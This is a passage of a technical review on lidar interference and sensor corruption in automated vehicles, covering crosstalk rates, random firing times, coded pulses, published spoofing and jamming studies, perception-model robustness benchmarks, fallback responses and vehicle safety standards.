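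Grollius cites a limit from the road-vehicle safety standard of less than one hardware failure in 10 million hours, and notes that only the total probability of interference, not the timing odds alone, can be compared with it. The two scanners in the example above produce about four ghost points per hour. If every ghost point that passed the filters counted as a failure, the filters would have to stop all but about one in 37 million. In practice, a single false point seldom causes a dangerous reaction, so the acceptable error rate depends on how the driving software uses the points.

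None of these experiments measured current car lidars in dense traffic, and results from two units may not hold for more. Alomari cites a method in which each unit changes its timing when it detects interference. The method reduced interference by 70.3% with two lidars but by only 3.5% with five.

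## Rejecting light pulses that a lidar unit did not send

Lidar units also need defences inside the sensor, because filtering a finished scan cannot restore a lost echo. Some defences keep light from other sources away from the detector. Others give the unit's own pulses a timing, pattern or optical frequency that other light is unlikely to share.

### Narrow filters and fields of view

An optical filter in front of the detector blocks light outside a band of wavelengths. It removes most daylight but blocks little of the light from other lidars that use the same kind of laser. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) examined nine lidars, seven of which worked at 905 nm.

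The filter also has to let through the unit's own laser light at every operating temperature. A laser diode's wavelength shifts by about 3 nm for every 10 °C, according to a data sheet cited in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. The shift is about 24 nm between −20 °C and 60 °C, so a filter much narrower than that needs a temperature-stabilised laser.

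Narrowing the receiver's field of view also keeps out some foreign light. Halving the field's width and height cuts the area from which such light can enter to a quarter, and the unit loses no signal as long as the receiver still covers the spot its own laser illuminates.

*Alien Pulse Rejection in Concurrent Firing LIDAR* (2022) describes three simple measures for operators: tilting each unit forward by 2° to 3°, switching the laser off in directions where nobody needs data, and running the motors at different speeds. Different speeds prevent two units from facing each other on every turn, but they do not make chance alignments rarer on average. According to the study, tilting is not enough on its own.

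### Random variation of firing times

A unit can add a random delay before each shot. Another lidar's pulses then arrive at a different point in each listening window, while the delay of a true echo, which the unit measures from its own shot, stays the same. If the firing time varies by 1 µs, the foreign pulse spreads over

c × 1 µs / 2 = 150 m

of apparent range. In a unit that adds up 1,000 shots, a pulse that would have put 1,000 counts into one 10 ns bin now puts about 10 into each of 100 bins. The protection works even if the other unit fires at perfectly regular intervals, because only the difference between the two timings matters.

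Random timing also helps detectors that record only the first photon after each shot. If foreign pulses are spread evenly across a 200 m window, they arrive before the echo from an object at 40 m in only 20% of shots, so they can no longer block nearly all of that object's echoes.

Sato and colleagues measured the firing intervals of five lidars in their 2023 study. The last column converts the variation into apparent range.

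| Lidar | Variation in firing interval | Apparent range |
|---|---|---|
| Leddar Pixell | 1.3 µs in total | 195 m in total |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 0.4 µs in total | 60 m in total |
| Livox Horizon | 0.3 µs in total | 45 m in total |
| Intel L515 | standard deviation 25 ns | standard deviation 3.7 m |
| Robosense Helios | standard deviation 5 ns | standard deviation 0.75 m |

The study's own figures in metres give twice as much variation, apparently because the conversion did not halve the distance for the round trip. Its simulations therefore used more variation than the sensors had.

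Random delays take little time. A unit that fires again as soon as its 1.33 µs window closes would fire 27% fewer shots with delays of up to 1 µs, but one that fires every 20 µs can fit them into its idle time. However, random timing alone does not reject foreign pulses. If a unit measures each direction with a single shot, a foreign pulse still produces a false point, although neighbouring false points no longer line up like a surface. The unit has to compare several measurements to discard the point.

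### Requiring several shots to agree

Suppose a unit fires four times in the same direction and accepts a range only if at least three echoes fall into the same 10 ns bin, which is 1.5 m deep. If a false echo is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 1.33 µs window, its chance of landing in a given bin is p = 10 / 1,333 = 0.0075. The chance that exactly three of four false echoes land there is

4 × p³ × (1 − p) ≈ 1.7 in a million.

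The window has 133 such bins, so the chance of a false match at any range is about 1 in 4,500 if a foreign pulse enters every window. If only one window in 15 contains a foreign pulse, as in the earlier example of two units facing each other, the chance falls to about 1 in 15 million. Fixed bins can split a true echo between two neighbouring bins. A sliding 10 ns window avoids this but roughly triples the number of false matches.

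These figures hold only if the false echoes are independent. Without random timing, two units with matching periods could produce four false echoes at the same range, and the rule would accept them every time.

The rule also rejects some real objects. If the unit detects an object's echo in 95% of shots, the object passes the three-of-four test 98.6% of the time. A dark or distant object detected in half of all shots passes only 31% of the time.

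Extra shots take time as well. With a 200 m range, one laser can fire at most 750,000 times per second, which allows 75,000 directions at 10 frames per second. Four shots per direction leave three options:

- 18,750 directions per frame
- 2.5 frames per second
- a range of 50 m

Several lasers working in parallel can ease this trade-off, but each pulse adds to the light that reaches a bystander's eye. Where eye safety already limits the laser's power, a unit that fires N pulses per measurement must give each pulse 1/N of that power. Sato and colleagues estimate that this reduces the range to about 1/√N of its original value, so four pulses would halve it.

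Lidar units with detectors that respond to single photons can also filter light within one shot. In coincidence detection, as Grollius describes it, the unit registers an event only if at least two photons arrive within roughly the length of a laser pulse. This removes much of the daylight, whose photons arrive at random times, but not pulses from another lidar, which also deliver many photons at once.

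Grollius therefore developed further methods for units that collect many shots in a histogram. One algorithm recognises several laser pulses in the same histogram, an optical-power threshold indicates interference, and another method suppresses it. The dissertation evaluates recognition and suppression on simulated and measured data. The threshold is useful because a direct beam from another unit can be far brighter than any echo. However, recognising the other peaks does not restore a suppressed true peak, so random timing is still necessary.

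### Coded pulses and correlation

Instead of a single pulse, a unit can send a pattern of pulses and look for the same pattern in the returning light. The receiver shifts a copy of the pattern along the signal and, at each position, adds up the light where pulses should be:

C(t) = r(t + t₁) + r(t + t₂) + … + r(t + t_N),

where r is the received signal and t₁ to t_N are the times of the pulses in the pattern. This is a simple form of correlation. If all pulses have strength 1, a four-pulse echo scores 4 at the correct delay, while a single foreign pulse scores at most 1. A foreign pulse ten times as strong would score 10, however, so the receiver should limit each pulse's contribution or count pulses instead of adding up their strength.

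*Alien Pulse Rejection in Concurrent Firing LIDAR* tested a longer code in simulation. The proposed unit measures 128 directions at once, using 27 pulses for each. The pulses carry a checksum and a random identifier for the current angle, and a random spreading code determines their pattern. The unit discards any signal whose identifier, checksum or spreading code does not match.

The simulation placed two units along a concrete road barrier, on vehicles that were approaching each other, following one another or driving side by side. It ran for 24 hours of operation in each arrangement:

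| Unit A | Unit B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single pulses | Single pulses | Both recorded false ranges |
| Coded pulses | Single pulses | None for A, more than before for B |
| Coded pulses | Coded pulses | None for either |

Unit B performed worse in the second case because it could receive 27 foreign pulses per measurement instead of one. A manufacturer that adopts long codes may protect its own customers but increase interference for everyone with an older lidar. Most of the false ranges were isolated, but some covered up to 20 neighbouring angles, enough to resemble an object.

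The code may work less well on real surfaces. According to the study, irregular objects could distort the returning pattern until the unit can no longer decode it. The study leaves dense groups of lidars to future work and does not establish how much the code would shorten the lidar's range. Sato and colleagues estimate that splitting the power among 27 pulses would reduce a 200 m range to 38 m. Adding up the echoes before deciding whether there is an object recovers part of the loss. If the noise in each echo is independent, the range falls only by a factor of the fourth root of 27, to about 88 m.

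Commercial units use much shorter codes. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses per measurement and appears to vary the interval between them. Sending two pulses reduces range only slightly but allows few distinct codes. If the interval can lie anywhere within a 200 ns span and the receiver tolerates an error of 5 ns either way, there are about 20 distinguishable intervals, and a pair of pulses with a random interval in that span matches 5% of the time.

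### Scheduling units on the same vehicle

Lidar units on one vehicle can share a clock and take turns firing. If each fires every 20 µs and listens for 1.33 µs, 15 units can operate without their listening windows overlapping. This prevents both direct and scattered interference between them, which locking only their rotations does not.

With a tight schedule, one unit can detect a late echo of another unit's pulse. An echo from a large reflective sign 250 m away returns after 1.67 µs, when the next unit has already been listening for 0.33 µs, so that unit would record the sign as an object at 50 m. Leaving an empty slot after each window prevents this error for objects closer than 400 m but reduces the number of units to seven.

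The lidar units on a vehicle still need random timing to guard against interference from lidars in other vehicles, and they can keep using it as long as they all delay their shots by the same random amount.

Scheduling also makes it easier for two lidars to cover the same area. Sato and colleagues note that interference discourages such overlap, so a vehicle with several lidars may have only one covering any given area.

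### Continuous-wave lidar and the claim of immunity

A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar sends a continuous beam whose optical frequency rises or falls steadily in a sweep called a chirp. The receiver mixes the echo with light from the same laser. Because the laser's frequency has changed while the echo was travelling, the mixture pulsates at the difference between the two frequencies, known as the beat frequency:

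f = S × 2R / c,

where S is the rate at which the frequency changes and R the range. With a chirp of 1 GHz in 10 µs, a stationary object at 100 m produces a beat of 67 MHz and one at 200 m a beat of 133 MHz. The receiver can ignore anything higher.

Light from another laser rarely produces a steady beat in this band. At a wavelength of 1,550 nm, a difference of 0.01 nm between two lasers amounts to 1.25 GHz, almost ten times the highest frequency the receiver needs. Sunlight and ordinary lidar pulses also have no fixed relation to the outgoing chirp, so they add noise spread over many frequencies. This noise can hide a weak echo, and a very bright beam may overload the detector, but neither looks like an object.

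A chirp from a similar unit is more troublesome. If its slope differs by 10%, the beat frequency moves by 100 MHz during the sweep and spreads over 150 m of apparent range. If the slopes are equal and the frequency difference falls within the receiver's band, the beat frequency stays constant and looks like a real object.

Engineers know this problem from car radar, which also uses chirps. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (2026) reports that another radar's chirps raise the noise if they differ from the radar's own, and can create ghost targets if they are similar. According to a note by the chip maker Texas Instruments, two radars whose chirps have exactly the same slope interfere only if the chirps start at nearly the same time. The resulting ghost has a random distance and velocity.

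Lidar has an additional safeguard, because the lasers' optical frequencies also have to match. If two units with identical chirps differ in frequency at random by up to 10 GHz either way, the beat would fall within 133 MHz of zero about 1.3% of the time. A match is more likely in a traffic jam full of the same model, and units with closely controlled lasers could match more often.

FMCW lidar is therefore resistant to interference but not immune to it. In *Mutual Interference in FMCW Lidar Systems*, Esen (2025) examines the claim that these units are less susceptible, using a simulator built to find the conditions under which they disturb each other. The main drawback of FMCW lidar is price. Grollius notes that the widely tunable laser can make longer-range FMCW units more expensive than pulsed ones.

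### Deliberate interference

Manufacturers introduced random timing and coded pulses so that several lidars could work near one another. An attacker may send pulses to create a false object or hide a real one. Creating a false object of a chosen shape requires pulses that arrive at predictable moments, which random timing prevents. But hiding an object only requires enough light from another source to drown out its echoes.

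Early experiments focused on the Velodyne VLP-16, whose firing pattern is regular. Shin and colleagues added about 10 false points to its scans in 2017. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Cao, Xiao and colleagues, raised the number to about 60 and targeted the object detector of Baidu's Apollo driving software. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports a 75% success rate for this attack. The survey also lists defences that Shin and colleagues proposed, including random pulse shapes and directions, a narrower receiving angle and several sensors with overlapping views.

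By 2023, Sato and colleagues could insert more than 6,000 false points into the output of a VLP-16 lidar, enough to draw a complete car. The VLP-16 was the only one of the seven lidars they tested on which they could draw a chosen shape. The other older model fires two lasers at once, so they couldn't control each point separately, and the five newer models use random timing or coded pulses.

The benefit of random timing also depended on the object-detection software. In simulations, five detectors trained on the same dataset reported a false car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing and in 16% to 34% with it. When one of these detectors was trained on a different dataset, it reported the false car every time, even with random timing. This version had learned to recognise cars from as few as ten points, which helps it detect partly hidden vehicles but also means it can mistake scattered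 false points for a car.

Sato and colleagues recommend as much variation as possible, but their results do not show that more variation consistently helps. Against one detector, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases with the Helios's small variation and 60% with the Pixell's much larger variation.

Hiding objects worked on most of the newer units. The table shows the share of points that disappeared within the affected angles in tests at up to 10 m.

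| Lidar | Defence | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Two lasers at once | 72% |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 91% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 80% |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 25% |
| Hesai XT32 | Coded pulse pairs | 2% |

The Helios figure is low mainly because the unit has a very tall field of view. In the central part, where cars and pedestrians appear, its losses were similar to the others'. The Ouster OS1-32 lost only 28 points, but the testers had no laser of matching wavelength, so the result is weak evidence of how the unit would perform against an attacker who has one.

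In a driving simulation at 40 km/h, the car hit a parked vehicle in all ten trials with the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios if the attack began at least 18 m away. The car never hit the vehicle with the XT32.

In the later study, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Sato and colleagues overcame that advantage with a stronger attack, which removed 96% of the XT32's points within the target area in a stationary indoor test. Outdoors, a detector missed a car 12 m away in 98% of frames over 15 seconds. The XT32 used the same coded pairs as before, but so many more foreign pulses arrived that some matched the expected interval by chance.

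The same study tested a car moving at up to 60 km/h, with the attack starting from about 110 m away. The next table shows how often the detector missed a pedestrian at 60 km/h. The rates without an attack are calculated from the study's detection rates for normal drives.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
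| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Livox Horizon uses random timing, and the Hesai AT128 uses coded pulses. For the Horizon, the attack clearly caused the misses. For the AT128 at 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without the attack, so the 50% miss rate there is no evidence of an effect. The results farther away are more worrying, because a car travelling at 60 km/h would have to recognise the pedestrian at about 37 m to stop in time. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 m at that speed, and one second of reaction time adds another 17 m.

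The tests of software-controlled driving used the older VLP-32c and low speeds. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h and, at up to 15 km/h, stopped for a wall that did not exist. These tests show that false sensor data can affect braking, but not how a current commercial robotaxi with several kinds of sensor would react.

Two papers from 2026 support the distinction between creating and hiding objects. *D-SLAMSpoof*, which presents an attack on vehicle-positioning software, describes lidars with random pulses as an effective defence against false points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* concludes from earlier tests that neither random timing nor coded pulses are enough to keep a car from missing pedestrians when an attacker floods the sensor. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the complete received signal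 instead of the few echoes a unit normally reports.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a chip designed to strengthen the code by varying both the interval between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths. Distance and surface weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio is unchanged when they return, unless the receiver saturates. Varying the ratio adds more codes without adding pulses. If a receiver can distinguish 20 intervals and 5 ratios, a random pair matches 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 20.

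With a pedestrian 40 m away, the method preserved 73% of the measurements under attack, compared with none without it. This is a first demonstration, since Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice indoors at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. They tested only one kind of attack, and an attacker who relays the unit's own pulses would reproduce the interval and the ratio. The method also shortens the unit's range, because the weaker pulse has to remain detectable, and at 60% of the other's strength it reaches only about 77% as far.

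### What an interference test should measure

ISO's draft interference test uses a second unit of the same model. This is a sensible way to test for accidental interference, because identical units share a wavelength and have similar timing, so an optical filter cannot separate their pulses. However, an ordinary lidar does not reproduce a deliberate attack, in which the pulses may be brighter and far more frequent.

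A unit that discards every doubtful echo could also do well on the draft's count of displaced points while losing real objects. A buyer should therefore ask how many true points disappear when the second unit is on, with a separate count for weak echoes because agreement rules reject them most often.

Grollius built a demonstrator that could make such tests easier to repeat. It stands in front of a lidar and simulates a target with a chosen distance and reflectance, along with adjustable interfering light. A tester can therefore make the interfering pulse arrive before the target's echo, the timing most likely to hide an object, instead of waiting for two unsynchronized lidars to produce it by chance.

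## Detecting corrupted sensor data and choosing a safe response

The vehicle's software has to decide how far to rely on each lidar scan or camera frame it receives. Defences inside a lidar unit reject many foreign pulses, but they don't protect against mud on the cover, a snow shower or a lost network packet. The software has to infer these problems from patterns in the data, but ordinary scenes can produce similar patterns.

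| Corruption | Sign in the data | What can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost points from other lidars | Isolated points that jump in range, often with a real surface behind them | Leaves, wire fences, window glass |
| Missing beams | The same rows or directions stay empty in every scan | Open sky, very dark surfaces |
| Dust, spray, rain or snow | Many close returns in changing positions, few distant ones | Hedges, overhanging branches |
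| Dirty or blocked camera | A blurred or dark patch that stays put while the scene moves | Part of the vehicle in view |
| Damaged camera pixels | Dots or lines at fixed pixel positions | Distant lights while the vehicle is stationary |
| Stale or frozen frame | An old timestamp, or exactly repeated data | A motionless scene, though its noise still varies |
| Dropped frame | A gap in the frame numbers | A sensor restart |

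Researchers have studied how weather affects lidar far more than they have studied interference between lidar units. Schalling, Ljungberg and Mohan (2019), in *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception*, reviewed 24 publications on the limits of lidar. Twelve covered rain and one covered interference.

Dust can create a false obstacle and hide real ones at the same time. In *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021), Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues placed a car 16 m and a truck 40 m from two lidars in a garage, then released dust 6 m from the sensors. Both vehicles remained detectable through thin dust, but dense dust reflected a lot of light and hid them completely. Deleting the dust points would prevent needless braking for the cloud, but the hidden vehicles would still be missing from the data.

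### How much corrupted data harms perception models

Most robustness benchmarks add simulated corruption to recorded drives and measure how far a model's score falls. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 34 lidar models this way, with eight corruptions at three levels of severity. Some of the models perform detection (drawing boxes around objects), and others perform segmentation (assigning a class such as "road" or "car" to every point).

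To simulate crosstalk, Kong and colleagues moved randomly chosen points by large random distances. They moved 0.6% to 1% of the points in SemanticKITTI, a dataset from a 64-beam lidar, and 3% to 12% in nuScenes, which comes from a 32-beam lidar. The table gives segmentation scores on nuScenes, averaged over the three levels. The scores are mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between predicted and correct labels, averaged over the classes. A perfect score is 100.

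| Model | Clean | Crosstalk | Missing beams | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkUNet | 75.8 | 26.6 | 68.5 | 53.6 | 40.4 |
| WaffleIron | 76.1 | 33.1 | 65.2 | 56.1 | 49.6 |
| GFNet | 76.8 | 66.8 | 64.5 | 69.6 | 71.8 |
| FRNet | 75.1 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 71.2 | 66.5 |
| HARP-NeXt | 77.1 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 65.6 |

The last two rows come from *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same corruptions to newer models. The paper describes retraining every model, but its scores for the older models on corrupted data match Robo3D's almost exactly, so they are probably not independent confirmation of Robo3D's results.

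The clean scores differ by two points but the crosstalk scores differ by 40, so accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to resistance to interference. The ranking also depends on the sensor. On SemanticKITTI, crosstalk lowers MinkUNet's score only from 62.8 to 58.3, while GFNet's falls from 63.0 to 17.1, even though far fewer points move. A manufacturer therefore needs to repeat the test with data from its own lidar.

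Crosstalk often affects detection less. In Robo3D's tests on KITTI, another 64-beam dataset, crosstalk lowered the CenterPoint detector's average precision from 68.7 to 66.0, while fog lowered it to 53.1 and snow to 48.6. Average precision combines the share of real objects found with the share of detections that are correct.

The simulation also leaves out part of the danger, because real interference can produce clusters that resemble a surface, whereas randomly moved points are mostly scattered. Robo3D's segmentation score also ignores the labels a model gives to the moved points, so labeling a ghost point "pedestrian" does not lower the score.

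### When bad data is worse than no data

Many vehicles combine lidar and cameras in a single fusion detector. The next table shows how mean average precision on nuScenes changes when one kind of sensor stops working.

| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
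| MoME | 71.2 | 42.4 | 63.2 |

BEVFusion detects essentially nothing without lidar, even when its cameras still work. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) introduced Grace-BEV, which adds a camera path that does not depend on lidar and was trained with one sensor sometimes missing. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) also trained its detector on either sensor alone. When one sensor is absent, this detector passes on the features of the other, so something else must first recognise that a sensor has failed.

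A corrupted sensor that keeps sending data can do more harm than a missing one. In *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026), MoME, a detector designed for sensor failures, scored 42.4 with no lidar but only 10.8 with lidar crosstalk at the second of five severity levels. For MoME, a check that recognised the crosstalk and switched the lidar off would have been far better than continuing to use it. In published results averaged over all five levels, however, crosstalk lowered BEVFusion's score by only about one point. These crosstalk tests use a different benchmark from Robo3D, although both benchmarks call their datasets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

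Thai and colleagues instead trained small modules that correct the features inside an existing detector. On KITTI, these modules raised average precision for cars in snow from 34.6 to 54.7 and added 3.5 ms per frame. MoME under crosstalk improved only from 10.8 to 16.3.

### Checking a single scan

Checking that the data is complete and recent takes the least computation. Software can count the columns in a scan, look for gaps in their numbering and subtract the capture time from the current time. If one packet carries 16 of a scan's 1,024 columns, losing it leaves a gap of 5.6°. At 30 m the gap is 2.9 m wide, enough to hide a car seen from behind. The software should mark this area as unknown, because missing points do not mean the road is clear.

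The age of the data matters because the vehicle and other road users keep moving. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s covers 3 m in 0.1 s. The software can correct for the vehicle's own motion but must estimate the motion of other road users. Essl and colleagues tested BEVFusion with camera and lidar data from different moments. Its nuScenes detection score, which combines precision with errors in position, size and speed, fell from 70.3 to between 62.8 and 46.8, depending on the severity of the mismatch. The sensors therefore need a shared clock, and each frame needs a maximum age.

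Slow processing can also leave the software working on outdated data. HARP-NeXt processes 14.1 nuScenes scans per second on an embedded computer, while the lidar produces 20. If the software queues every scan, the data it is working on gets 0.3 s older with each second of driving and is 3 s old after ten seconds. Skipping to the newest scan avoids the growing delay but discards about 30% of the scans.

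The next check compares the number and distribution of points with normal values. Zhang and colleagues tested three measures: the number of valid points, the number per occupied map cell, and the share of 5° directions that contain any points. They converted each measure z into a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = σ(4 × [(z − q₁₀) / (q₅₀ − q₁₀) − 0.5]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and q₁₀ and q₅₀ are the 10th percentile and the median in clean training data. The weight determines how much the detector uses lidar to place image features in three dimensions. A scan at the median gets 0.88 and one at the 10th percentile gets 0.12.

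Averaged over five kinds of sensor failure, these measures scored 44.6 to 45.1, compared with 35.5 for a fixed weight of 0.5 and 48.9 for a weight that the network learned. Simple counting therefore achieved about 70% of the learned weight's gain over the fixed one. However, one clean training scan in ten lies at or below the 10th percentile by definition, so the rule would largely withdraw lidar guidance from those scans too. A quiet country road may return few points even when the sensor has no fault. Counts also do not detect crosstalk that moves points without changing their number.

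Intensity and spacing can help identify individual bad points. Raindrops and snowflakes often produce weak, isolated returns, so a filter might delete weak points with few neighbours. However, such a filter can also delete points from real objects. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) describes a beam at the edge of a tree that measured a reflectance of only 2% to 4%. The filter can also miss dense dust, which can be bright enough to pass.

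Lidar points get farther apart with distance. With beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 1° apart vertically, neighbouring points on an upright surface 100 m away are 35 cm apart horizontally and 1.7 m vertically. A pedestrian at that distance may produce only one or two points. A filter that requires three neighbours within 20 cm would remove the pedestrian as well as snowflakes near the car. The maximum distance allowed between neighbours has to grow with range, and the software should keep rejected points available for later checks.

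### Looking for the shadow of a solid object

A solid object blocks the laser, so the area behind it should contain no points. For a lidar at height h and an object of height o at distance d, the shadow on flat ground has length

L = d × o / (h − o),

provided that the object is lower than the sensor. A box 0.5 m high, 20 m from a lidar mounted at 1.8 m, casts a shadow 7.7 m long. If the lidar records plenty of road surface inside that area, the supposed box is doubtful.

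The shadow check works best against sparse ghost points, because the beams between them still reach the real background. If foreign pulses replace the true echo in every direction across a false object, the area behind it will also be empty, so the shadow will look correct.

Some real objects cast no clear shadow. Rife and Li analysed an existing recording in which a researcher held a lidar almost still while it measured the same direction 30 times through a window. Three returns came from the glass, about 11.2 m away, and the rest from the room behind it. A shadow check would classify the returns from the glass as false, although a robot could collide with the window.

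An unexplained shadow in the lidar data can also indicate an obstacle. A black car may absorb so much light that it returns almost no points, but it still prevents the lidar from measuring the road behind it. The vehicle should be cautious when road surface is missing from the data, even if the detector reports no object.

### The price of waiting for several frames

Because many ghost points disappear or move between scans, software can require an object to appear in several frames before the vehicle reacts. Three frames at 10 Hz take 0.3 s, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 9 m. In general, the distance is

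distance = speed × number of frames / frame rate.

A rule can tolerate a missed frame. Suppose a detector finds a real object in 80% of frames and reports a false one at a given place in 1%, with independent errors in each frame:

| Required detections | Real object confirmed after three frames | False object confirmed after three frames |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 51% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 1 in 3,400 |
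| 1 of 3 | 99% | 1 in 34 |

The strictest rule would miss almost half of the real objects in the first three frames. The best rule depends on the response. Preparing the brakes after one detection does little harm if the detection is false, but full braking may justify waiting for a second detection.

The software must also predict where the object will be in the next frame. If two cars approach each other, each at 30 m/s, the distance between them shrinks by 6 m per frame at 10 Hz, so a rule that requires an object to stay in the same place would reject an oncoming car.

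This check misses errors that persist. A dust cloud can stay in place for seconds, dirt blocks the same beams until someone removes it, and lidars with matching firing periods can produce a ghost at a steady range. Real surfaces can also appear intermittently. If each scan has an independent 10% chance of recording the glass of a window like the one in that recording, the chance that three consecutive scans all record it is one in a thousand.

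### When sensors agree and when they fail together

A ghost caused by another lidar normally appears in neither the camera image nor the radar data. Radar also penetrates dust and fog better than lidar and measures speed directly. Comparing the sensors is therefore a strong check if each could have detected a real object there. At night, an object's absence from the camera image is weak evidence that it is a ghost, and radar may miss a pedestrian beside a large metal vehicle.

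A system that checks camera and lidar data against each other has to do so before merging the data, or use a separate detector for each sensor. A fusion detector such as BEVFusion combines features from both sensors without necessarily checking whether they agree.

Suppose two sensors each miss 5% of obstacles, and their misses are independent. If the vehicle reacts only when both report an obstacle, it misses 9.75% of obstacles. If it reacts when either one does, it misses only 0.25% but also reacts to false alarms from either sensor. A common compromise is to brake gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and hard when both do.

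The weak point is the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. If fog is present 1% of the time and makes both sensors miss the same half of all obstacles, the combined miss rate rises from 0.25% to about 0.75%, and two-thirds of the misses occur in fog. In those cases both sensors report an empty road, so comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated weather that affected cameras and lidar together. In the heaviest snow, BEVFusion scored 0.5 and the version with the camera fallback scored 2.5. A camera-only detector scored 0.0 and a lidar-only detector scored 1.3, so neither sensor was a usable fallback. Several sensors can also fail together because of mud across the front of the vehicle, a failed power supply, an error in their shared clock or a collision that knocks them out of alignment.

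### Lidar light that damages cameras

A lidar can also damage a camera permanently. In January 2019, Jit Ray Chowdhury photographed an AEye lidar at the CES trade show in Las Vegas. Afterwards, every picture from his $1,998 Sony camera showed bright spots and lines. AEye offered to replace the camera. The company's chief executive, Luis Dussan, said that the lidar was safe for eyes but that camera sensors can be far more sensitive to lasers and occasionally suffer heat damage.

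In 2025, a widely shared video showed coloured dots appearing as someone filmed the lidar on a Volvo EX90 with a phone's telephoto lens. Volvo advises people not to point a camera directly at the lidar, because the laser can damage the camera's sensor.

Both lidars worked at about 1,550 nm. Fluid in the eye absorbs most light of this wavelength before it reaches the retina, so eye-safety limits allow stronger pulses than at 905 nm. A camera has no such fluid, and its lens can concentrate the beam on a few pixels. An eye-safety certificate is therefore not evidence that a lidar is safe for cameras.

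Both cases involved consumer cameras at close range. Vehicle cameras usually have wider lenses and smaller apertures, which should reduce the risk, but a traffic jam can keep a camera near a lidar for several minutes. A buyer should ask for a test with the actual camera, at the shortest expected distance and for a realistic length of time. While the vehicle moves, software can look for pixels that stay unusually bright or dark. It can fill in a few damaged pixels using their neighbours, but a growing number is a reason to replace the camera.

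### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to discard individual lidar points, which is reasonable for isolated returns where other beams still show open road. For a cluster in the vehicle's path, it is safer to lower the detection's confidence score and keep tracking the object so that the next frame or another sensor can confirm it. If a whole sensor is unreliable, the software should switch to a model trained to work without it.

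The vehicle then has to drive within what the remaining sensors can detect. If they reliably detect obstacles up to a distance D, the speed v must satisfy

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ D,

where t is the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With t = 1 s and a = 5 m/s², a range of 80 m allows 85 km/h and a range of 40 m allows 56 km/h. Waiting 0.3 s for three frames lowers the second figure to 52 km/h. A persistence check thus costs speed even when it never rejects a real object.

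If no safe speed remains, the vehicle has to come to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. A slow warehouse robot can usually just stop, but a car needs time and working sensors. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², the upper target in the UN's rules for automated lane keeping, a car at 30 m/s takes 7.5 s and 112 m to stop. Stopping in a motorway lane exposes the occupants to traffic from behind, while reaching the hard shoulder requires a clear view to the side and rear. The sensors needed for the stop should therefore not share power or data connections with those most likely to fail.

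The vehicle should be more cautious about resuming normal operation than about leaving it. If it slows after half a second of bad data but speeds up after one good frame, intermittent spray will make it brake and accelerate repeatedly.

### What the vehicle safety standards require

A lidar can misclassify dust as a wall even when none of its parts is broken. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality", while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a broken circuit. To follow ISO 21448, developers must identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, assess the risk and reduce it, for example by adding a sensor or forbidding automated driving in heavy snow. They must then test the known hazardous situations, look for unknown ones and continue monitoring vehicles on the road.

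ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data fit its intended use, and use a structured argument and evidence to support the claim that it is safe enough. The document also covers monitoring after release. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

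Neither document sets a minimum benchmark score or a fixed list of corruptions. A Robo3D result can support the claim that a developer tested a known condition, but an average score does not measure how often a vehicle would hit someone. The developer has to connect the score to that risk with specific requirements. For instance, the software might have to detect the loss of a 5° sector within 0.2 s, treat the area as unknown and limit the speed accordingly. Engineers can then test the whole sequence by removing that sector from live data and measuring when the vehicle slows down.

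## Measuring resistance to presentation attacks

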